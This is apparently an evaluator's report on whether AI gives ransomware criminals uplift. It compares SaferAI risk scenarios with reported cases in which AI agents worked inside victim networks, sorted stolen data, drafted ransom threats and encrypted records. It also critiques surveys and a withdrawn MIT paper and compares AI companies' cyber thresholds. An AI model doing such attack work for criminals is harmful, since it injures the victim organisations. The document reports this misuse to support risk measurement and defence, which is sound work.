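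| | Attackers | Victims | Way in | Extortion | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI SME scenario | Ten people | Companies with 75 to 250 employees | Unpatched internet-facing systems | Theft and encryption | Depends on the level of AI |
| Claude Code campaign, 2025 | One person | At least 17 organisations, including government and healthcare | Vulnerable remote-access systems and login details | Theft only | Worked inside networks, sorted stolen data, suggested ransoms |
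| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Loosely connected individuals | Software providers and their customers, an airline, an energy company | Mostly stolen credentials | Theft only | Nearly all the work in one affiliate's attacks |
| JadePuffer, 2026 | At least one person | One undisclosed organisation | An unpatched internet-facing system | Encryption that nobody could reverse | The technical steps, once a person had set up the attack |

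Two more cases became public in November 2026. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave AI agents stolen credentials and let them work towards administrator access. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, 2026) describes a ransomware attack in which a person and an AI agent split the work.

These cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic says its 2026 report covers the most notable and novel misuse it found, and the company can see only what criminals do with its own models.

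PromptLock, a widely reported piece of ransomware, was a prototype built by university researchers, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. It uses an AI model to write the malicious code while the program runs. The security company ESET, which named it, had thought it was the first AI-powered ransomware in criminal use. Like a test on a simulated network, a prototype is evidence of what AI can do, but an evaluator should not count it as an attack.

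### One person or ten?

In SaferAI's model, ten people complete about 13 successful attacks a year, or 16 if they only steal data. The person in the Claude Code campaign may have hit 17 organisations in a month. Some may have lost little, and Anthropic reports ransom demands but no payments. Even if only two of the attacks counted as successes, someone who kept up that pace would complete 24 successful attacks a year. Keeping it up might be difficult, since Anthropic noticed the campaign and banned the accounts.

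The two convicted LockBit affiliates each carried out at least four to six attacks a year, so the difference is striking, but we can't tell how much of it was due to AI. The criminal gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods, and its detail suggests an experienced attacker who could have robbed some of these organisations without AI, only more slowly. Anthropic's conclusion that one person with AI can have the impact of a whole criminal team is plausible, but the report doesn't compare this criminal with a similar one working without AI.

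In another case from the 2025 report, AI seems to have supplied knowledge the criminal lacked, as well as labour. A seller in Britain had been offering ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200 since at least January 2025, but apparently couldn't write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. The seller is closer to an operator than to the affiliates in SaferAI's scenario.

Cheap ransomware like this would mainly affect the number of groups. A buyer would pay far less than the one-bitcoin deposit that LockBit asked of applicants, but wouldn't get a well-known name to frighten victims with. Anthropic describes the seller's advertisements but no attacks using the software. The case is therefore evidence that AI can help someone enter the market, but not that it led to more crime.

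### Stolen logins and stolen data

Only JadePuffer clearly matches SaferAI's entry route. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with compromised credentials. One affiliate automatically downloaded 1.8 million mobile apps and searched them for passwords and access tokens that developers had left in the code. This use of credentials fits the fall in exploited weaknesses that Sophos found in its 2026 survey, although Verizon found a rise.

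SaferAI's exercises for the entry step barely measure how well AI can search through millions of files for working passwords, so an evaluator who relied on them could miss much of the help that the ShinyHunters affiliates got from AI.

AI may also make theft without encryption more profitable. A criminal with a terabyte of stolen files has to find the embarrassing or valuable ones, which used to take a lot of reading. In the 2025 campaign, Claude Code analyzed stolen financial records to suggest how much each victim could pay, and drafted threats based on the victim's donors, salaries or government contracts. The demands were generally between $75,000 and $500,000.

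SaferAI didn't ask its experts about collecting data or copying it out, but the Anthropic cases suggest that AI can save time on both. An evaluator should count the time saved as more attempts rather than as a better chance of success.

The ShinyHunters cases also make it unclear what counts as one victim. After breaching a software provider, one affiliate took data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. SaferAI's model would treat this as one successful attack costing about $0.8m. If each customer spent $20,000 investigating the theft, that alone would add $4m.

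The JadePuffer attack did damage without a workable plan for getting paid. Financial Express's *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* reports that the AI encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records. But ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports that the victim couldn't have recovered the data even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note also appears to be one that explanatory articles often use as an example, so the attacker might not have received the money.

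Damage like this belongs in the estimate of harm, but a group that depends on ransoms couldn't keep working this way. An evaluator who only asks whether AI can complete an attack would miss the difference between causing damage and sustaining a ransomware operation.

### Faster work with familiar methods

The attacks in Anthropic's 2026 report relied on stolen credentials, unpatched devices, phishing and other methods defenders already knew. Anthropic thinks the main change is that AI now does much of the labour, at high speed and against many victims at once. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so how independently the AI acts is a poor measure of harm.

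JadePuffer fits this pattern too. Its AI went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds, but a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers. The database login details came from an earlier break-in. Sysdig's research director said none of the techniques were new or sophisticated.

Faster work doesn't always change the outcome. A ShinyHunters affiliate went from first access to bulk theft at one software company in only hours, but ransomware criminals were already spending less than a day inside networks in 2023. If nobody at a company is watching its alerts, saving a few more hours probably does little to raise the attacker's chance of success, though it lets the attacker start on the next victim sooner.

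Anthropic argues that lower costs will also make some targets worth attacking for the first time. If AI halves the cost of an attempt, criminals can get the same return from a company that would pay half as much. An evaluator who sees this happening should consider lowering SaferAI's limit of 75 employees, as well as raising the number of attempts.

The cases also provide some evidence on whether criminals can get access to the AI. Several criminals used keys stolen from Anthropic's paying customers, and one ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks. But Anthropic found no cyberattacks using its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, though it can't rule out misuse it didn't detect. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. SaferAI's assumption of full access therefore looks reasonable for widely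 available models but doubtful for the most restricted ones.

### Does AI play a part in 80% of attacks?

Surveys have led to much higher claims about criminals' use of AI. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) covers a poll by the security company Semperis of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. According to CBS News, 84% of the ransomware victims in the poll had experienced attacks in which criminals used AI.

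It isn't clear whether the 84% is a share of attacks or of victims. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* says that 84% of attacks used AI "in some way" and that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack. If the 84% is a share of victims and both phrases mean the same thing, about 48% of respondents were victims. That conflicts with Semperis' statement that 69% of respondents were targeted more than once in a year, but not with CBS News, which gives the 69% as a share of victims. If the 69% is a share of respondents, "AI-based" may describe a narrower group of attacks.

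A more basic problem is that victims rarely know how a criminal worked. They can see a well-written email or a fast intrusion, but not whether the attacker used AI to write the email or choose the company. Victims will therefore sometimes blame AI for a competent person's work or miss AI use that left no trace. AI use was unusually easy to recognise in JadePuffer because the code contained detailed notes on each step, which ITPro says a person wouldn't bother to write.

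Proofpoint (2026), another security company, surveyed 953 security professionals in March and April. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) reports that 65% of the organisations hit by ransomware thought AI had made the attack more effective. Proofpoint's *Two Thirds of Australian Organisations Affected by Ransomware Say AI Made These* (2026) reports that in Australia, 26% said AI had made the attack significantly more effective and 41% said somewhat more effective. 11% reported no evidence of AI.

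Whether AI made an attack more effective is closer to uplift than whether attackers used AI at all, but to answer that, victims have to compare the attack with one that never happened. An employee who fell for a polished email can't easily tell whether a clumsier one would have worked too. Semperis and Proofpoint also sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to publicise the threat.

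#### The withdrawn MIT paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024. This April 2025 working paper from MIT's Sloan business school and the company Safe Security attributed 2,272 of the attacks, or 80.83%, to groups that used AI, but its summary says that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks.

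The 2,272 attacks are all the attacks by eight groups, including 815 by LockBit and 548 by RansomHub. Siegel and colleagues labelled the groups as AI-enabled and counted every attack they made, whether or not anyone had found that AI was used in it. By that method, if one LockBit affiliate had used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all 815 LockBit attacks would count as AI-enabled.

The evidence for the labels was also poor. *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that the paper relied on advisories from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, none of which mention AI. For the group Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites an article whose title is a warning about AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper studied. The reference for FunkSec is more relevant, because that group is said to use AI, but FunkSec made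 only 74 of the attacks, or 2.6%.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these groups, said the claim about them was untrue and had no evidence behind it, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and posted a note saying it was being updated. Siegel said the paper's main points were that criminals' use of AI is increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that critics saw a possible conflict of interest, because two MIT professors sit on the board of Safe Security, which funds the collaboration.

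The critics were right about the 80% figure. The paper gave no way to tell how many gangs used AI, so rejecting the figure doesn't show that few did.

### Why using AI is not the same as uplift

Even if the 84% figure were correct, we could infer little about uplift from it. Suppose 84 of 100 attacks involved AI. If all 84 would have happened anyway and AI only saved the criminals some work, the uplift is 1. If none of them would have happened without AI, there would have been only 16 attacks, so the uplift is 100/16, or 6.25. The survey can't show where the true uplift lies between 1 and 6.25.

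A low share would be more informative because it would limit how large the uplift could be. If AI played a part in only five of 100 attacks, it could have added at most those five, so the uplift in the number of attacks couldn't be much above 1.05. This limit depends on a reliable count of AI use, and a high count would hardly limit the uplift at all.

Anthropic's 2026 report examines whether AI increases the speed, scale and depth of attacks. Its cases are good evidence that criminals can work faster and attack more victims with AI. They can't show how much harm the criminals would have done without it, because nobody observed the same criminals attacking the same organisations unaided.

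### Which observations should change the scenario?

A pattern across police records, incident reports and insurance claims would justify rewriting the scenario, but a single remarkable case would not. The table lists four patterns to look for and other possible causes of each.

| Observation | What to revise | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Lone affiliates complete as many attacks as groups once did | Team size, number of groups and attempts per group | More experienced people leave large gangs to work alone |
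| Theft without encryption becomes normal at small companies | Intent, the required steps, the payment rate and recovery costs | Better backups, or gangs wanting to save work |
| Criminals regularly exploit weaknesses within hours of a patch | Defences and the range of possible victims | More people publish ready-made exploits |
| Each affiliate hits more victims a year | Attempts, the chance of success, or both | One widely used product has a serious weakness |

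The evaluator also has to decide whether a change belongs in the baseline. Suppose AI lets one person do what used to take ten. If the evaluator changes the attacker from a group of ten to one person, but gives that person the group's output in the baseline, they will find almost no uplift, because the baseline already includes AI's effect. It would be better to estimate what one person could do without AI, or to keep the ten-person group and count the saved labour as uplift.

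If teams shrank for another reason, such as police action against large gangs, the smaller team belongs in both the baseline and the estimate with AI. Gangs were also already moving towards theft-only extortion before AI could do much of the work, so an evaluator shouldn't attribute that whole change to AI.

### Why a rise in victims isn't enough

Rising victim counts are weaker evidence than any of these patterns, even apart from the difficulty of knowing what would have happened without AI. In an invented example, police close a major gang and monthly attacks fall from 500 to 350. A year later, its affiliates have joined other gangs and attacks are back to 500, a 43% rise with no help from AI. If gangs also start listing 60% of their victims instead of 50%, the number of listed victims rises by 71%.

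Counts of ransomware groups are also hard to interpret. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that S-RM, a company that responds to cyberattacks, dealt with 67 ransomware groups in 2025, up from 58 a year earlier. Some of the groups may be old gangs under new names, and a company that handles more incidents will tend to meet more groups even if the total number of groups stays the same.

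AI companies could provide better evidence because their records can include failed attacks, which rarely appear in public data. Anthropic tracked 42 targets of one politically motivated attacker, who broke into at least 14 of them. That attacker wasn't seeking ransoms, so the one-in-three rate shouldn't be used in SaferAI's model, but similar records for extortionists would help estimate both the number of attempts and the success rate.

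Investigators could also learn from bans if they could track a group's attacks before and after it lost access to an AI system. A sharp fall in attacks would suggest that the AI had made a real difference. If the number of attacks didn't change, the AI may not have mattered much, or the group may have switched to another model.

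## When can estimates from two scenarios be compared?

Evaluators often want to know whether AI helps criminals more with one kind of attack than another. They can learn this from two scenarios only if the scenarios differ in a known way and the estimates come from the same method. SaferAI's two ransomware scenarios meet some but not all of these conditions.

### Small companies and large ones

SaferAI built the two scenarios to explore whether AI helps attackers take on larger, better-defended victims. The attackers and their methods are the same in both, but the victims differ in several ways.

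| | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 75 to 250 | Many hundreds to a few thousand |
| Annual revenue | $10m to $50m | $250m to $1bn |
| Security maturity, from MIL0 to MIL3 | MIL1 in every domain, MIL2 in some | MIL2 in every domain, MIL3 in some |
| Average ransom the group wants | About $100,000 | About $1m |

As AI improved, successful attacks rose sharply on small companies but only modestly on large ones. The number of groups attacking large companies also barely changed, so Murray and colleagues found no clear sign that AI lets groups target larger companies than before.

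For large companies, total harm fell below the baseline with late-2025 AI, even though the number of successful attacks didn't fall. The estimated harm per attack must therefore have dropped, which is consistent with the simulated experts' doubts about AI, since those concerned the size of the ransom. An evaluator could conclude from the same scenario that AI helps these attackers slightly or that it makes them less harmful, depending on which result they look at.

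The two scenarios are also a weak test of whether AI lets a group attack victims it otherwise couldn't, because this group can already attack large companies without AI. SaferAI gives LockBit as a historical example for both. A better test would use a weaker attacker, such as someone working alone who can break into small companies but not large ones.

Counting the groups in each scenario separately also hides any movement between scenarios. Suppose five groups switch from small companies to large ones while ten new groups start attacking small companies. Each scenario gains five groups, the same as if no groups had switched and five new ones had joined each scenario.

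SaferAI's other pair of scenarios, in which state-backed attackers sabotage small or large electricity networks, gave mixed results. The number of attackers targeting large networks rose relative to the number targeting small ones, which may be a sign that AI makes larger targets feasible. But successful attacks rose less against large networks. Murray and colleagues conclude that this question may need more direct modelling.

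### Three kinds of uplift

Efficacy uplift compares the chance of success with and without AI, and volume uplift compares the total number of attempts. Based on the simulated experts' most likely values for small companies, late-2025 AI gives an efficacy uplift of 1.7 and a volume uplift of 1.3, so the number of successful attacks rises by a factor of 2.2. Harm per attack also rises by about 12%, which brings the increase in total harm to a factor of 2.5.

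Scenarios can rank very differently on the number of attempts and the chance of success. In SaferAI's data-breach scenario, where criminals buy logins and steal data, late-2025 AI did not improve the chance of success, but it produced one of the two largest increases in the number of attempts among the nine scenarios. The claim that AI "helps data thieves more than ransomware groups" would therefore be true of the number of attempts but not of how often they succeed.

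SaferAI has no formula for target uplift, where AI lets attackers move on to larger victims, but an evaluator could ask when a larger victim becomes a better use of the group's time. Suppose a large company pays ten times the ransom of a small one, is equally likely to pay and takes four times as much work. The group then earns the same per day from both if its attacks on large companies succeed 40% as often as its attacks on small ones.

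| | Chance against small companies | Chance the group needs against large ones | Its actual chance against large ones | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.4% | 2.6% | 2.0% | Small |
| AI helps equally against both | 8.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | Small |
| AI helps more against large companies | 8.0% | 3.2% | 4.0% | Large |

In this invented example, AI that helps equally against strong and weak defences gives the group no new reason to switch targets. Target uplift depends on whether AI helps more against strong defences. It can also appear suddenly, since a small improvement may be enough to make large companies the better choice.

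### What has to stay the same

The evaluator needs the same kind of estimator for both scenarios. SaferAI's human experts estimated only the small-company scenario, and they gave much higher totals than the simulated experts did. If an evaluator compared the human estimates for small companies with the simulated estimates for large companies, most of the difference could come from who made the estimates.

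The attackers in both scenarios also need to have the same AI and the same access to it. An evaluator who assumes that safeguards stop half the groups in one scenario has to make a comparable assumption in the other, unless they want to study differences in access.

The two scenarios' baselines should come from the same period. In Sophos' surveys, the mean recovery cost across companies of all sizes fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025. Using the 2024 survey for large companies and the 2025 survey for small ones would make attacks on large companies look nearly twice as expensive, even if size made no difference.

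The definition of an attempt matters most when an attacker contacts many people at once. In SaferAI's access-broker scenario, a criminal sends hundreds or thousands of emails in one campaign, and an attack on a particular victim can begin only when someone clicks. Suppose AI lets the criminal send 5,000 emails per campaign instead of 1,000, while the number of campaigns stays the same. The volume uplift is 5 if the evaluator counts emails but 1 if they count campaigns. The estimate of total harm can be the same either way, because a larger campaign catches more victims, but the volume uplift can't be compared with one from a scenario that counts companies.

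Two estimates of harm in dollars can be compared only if they cover the same kinds of harm. The broker scenario includes the cost of ransomware attacks by people who buy the stolen logins. If an evaluator added its estimate to one from a ransomware scenario in which the affiliate buys access, they would count some attacks twice.

Finally, the evaluator has to compare the same statistic from each scenario, either the mean or the most likely value. The bars in SaferAI's uplift charts show the middle half of the estimates with AI, divided by the mean baseline, so they leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. For the small-company scenario, that baseline includes a range of one to 40 groups. Two scenarios may therefore have the same uplift even if their bars don't overlap.

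### Ratios and added harm

Even when all the conditions hold, the ranking can depend on whether the evaluator compares ratios or absolute changes. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Well-defended victims | Poorly defended victims |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without AI | 1% | 40% |
| Chance of success with AI | 3% | 50% |
| Efficacy uplift | 3 | 1.25 |
| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 20 | 100 |
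| Harm per success | $10m | $0.5m |
| Added harm per 1,000 attempts | $200m | $50m |

AI triples the chance of success against well-defended victims, but it adds five times as many successes against poorly defended victims as against well-defended ones. It still adds more harm against well-defended victims, because each success against them does much more damage.

Some errors in the baseline cancel out in a ratio. In the SaferAI SME scenario, late-2025 AI multiplies harm by about 2.5 and adds about $160m a year. If the true baseline were 20 groups instead of ten, and AI increased the number of groups in the same proportion, the ratio would still be about 2.5 but the added harm would double to about $320m. Ratios are therefore better for studying how AI changes an attack. Someone deciding where safeguards would prevent the most damage needs the added harm, even though it is more uncertain.

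### Changing only the entry route

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether AI helps a ransomware group more when the group exploits unpatched systems or when it uses stolen logins. SaferAI's data-breach scenario already uses bought logins, but comparing it with the SME scenario wouldn't answer this, because the two differ in much more than the entry route. The data thieves work alone or in groups of up to three, have about $10,000 and don't encrypt anything.

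A more controlled comparison would keep the SME scenario and change one line, so that the group tries to log in to a chosen company with a stolen password. That change would require rechecking several estimates.

| Estimate | Redo or keep? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Redo | A different share of attacks starts this way |
| Attempts per group | Redo | Finding and buying logins takes different work and costs money |
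| Chance of breaking in | Redo | The 60% is the chance that an exploit works |
| Chance of running code | Check | It may depend on which system the login opens |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | Redo | The stolen login may already belong to an administrator |
| The six later steps | Keep | The group has administrator rights by then in both versions |
| Ransom, payment rate and recovery cost | Keep | They depend mainly on the victim |

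The number of groups stays at about ten, because stolen logins and exploits started almost the same share of attacks in the survey SaferAI used.

The number of attempts could change more. SaferAI concluded that money doesn't limit its group, but it may limit a group that buys access. At $100 per login, 200 attempts would cost $20,000. But tested access to valuable companies costs thousands of dollars. At $3,000 each, 200 attempts would cost $600,000, more than half the group's resources.

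The evaluator also needs a new estimate of the chance of breaking in, which the SME scenario doesn't provide. If the other steps stayed the same, a 40% chance of getting in would give an overall success rate of 4.3%, and an 80% chance would give 8.5%. Without evidence for that estimate, the evaluator can't tell which entry route works better.

AI's effects on the number of groups, the number of attempts and the chance of breaking in also need new estimates, because for all three, SaferAI's exercises test how well AI handles software flaws.

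The evaluator should leave the victim's defences alone at first, even though it is tempting to update them as well. Suppose a stolen password gets the group in 45% of the time if the company doesn't require a second proof of identity for remote access, and 20% of the time if it does. The requirement doesn't affect the exploit, which bypasses the login. With the later steps unchanged, the overall chances of success are:

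| | No second proof of identity | Second proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Stolen password | 4.8% | 2.1% |

Changing the entry route to stolen passwords and strengthening the defence at the same time lowers the estimated success rate from 6.4% to 2.1%. The new route accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the fall and the stronger defence for 2.7, but an evaluator who saw only the combined result might conclude that stolen passwords are a much worse way in. Estimating all four combinations of route and defence also shows that the stronger defence helps against only one of the routes.

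Similarly, adding a scenario with a large company that has a small company's defences to SaferAI's two ransomware scenarios would help separate the effects of company size and security.

### Can company thresholds go on one scale?

AI companies set thresholds for when a model's abilities require extra safeguards. These thresholds also contain assumptions about attackers and defences, so they are as hard to compare as scenarios. The table uses the wording collected by the Frontier Model Forum. The companies may have revised that wording since.

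| Threshold | What the AI does | Victim's defences |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks, or finds and exploits useful weaknesses | "Reasonably hardened" for whole attacks, unspecified for weaknesses |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown weaknesses without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | "Hardened" |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm at "severe scale" | Unspecified |
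| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automates the whole break-in to a corporate network | "Fully patched, MFA-protected" |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Finds and exploits critical unknown weaknesses before defenders can fix them | Popular software that follows good security practice |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Enables fraud and scams that cause widespread economic damage | Unspecified |

None of these thresholds specifies a particular attacker. OpenAI's and Meta's mostly describe how much the AI can do by itself, while Google DeepMind's would also cover AI that makes human criminals more productive.

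The AI companies can't be ranked from strictest to most lenient, because each would catch something that another might miss. An AI system that automates ransomware against decently protected businesses that have missed one patch might reach OpenAI's High level but not Meta's Cyber 1. A system that ran long, convincing scams could reach Meta's Cyber 3 without breaking into any computer. One that made thousands of gangs slightly more effective might add enough harm to reach Google DeepMind's level without automating any complete attack.

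Whether the SaferAI SME scenario is relevant to a company's threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. Every victim in the scenario has an unpatched system, so even a huge rise in these attacks wouldn't show that AI had reached Meta's Cyber 1. Such a rise could count towards Google DeepMind's threshold, which is about added harm, but that threshold has no dollar figure for "severe" and no rule on whether to add up different kinds of crime.

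Setting thresholds in terms of expected harm would give everyone a common unit. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper points to aviation, where the American regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that risk thresholds measure risk more directly, but considers them hard to apply reliably because future risks are uncertain. SaferAI's own results support this concern. For the SME scenario with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' range runs from $9m to $1.7bn a year, which is too wide to show whether AI has crossed a threshold of, say, $1bn.

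### A record of assumptions

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by keeping a record with one row per assumption. At the top, they should note what applies to the whole scenario: the AI's ability, the attackers' access to it, the baseline period, the definition of an attempt, what the harm figure covers, who made the estimates, and whether the results are means or most likely values. The two example rows come from the SaferAI SME scenario. The sensitivity column shows total yearly harm, which is $102m in the baseline.

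| Field | Value | Range | Source and date | Alternatives rejected | Factors affected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that start with an exploit | 29% | None; SaferAI uses 32% in both its low and high counts of groups | Sophos survey, 2025, companies with 100 to 250 employees | 25%, same survey, companies with $10m to $50m in revenue | Number of groups | $82m at 25% |
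| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5m | Sophos survey, 2025, companies with 100 to 250 employees | $1.5m, Sophos survey, 2024, companies with $10m to $50m in revenue | Harm per success | About $60m to $213m |

In both rows, SaferAI chose a figure for companies with a similar number of employees over one for companies with similar revenue. Either choice is defensible, but an evaluator building a large-company scenario should make the same one. The "factors affected" column shows which estimates to revise when someone changes the description. If the group switches to stolen passwords, the evaluator has to replace the exploit share and recalculate the number of groups, but can keep the recovery cost.
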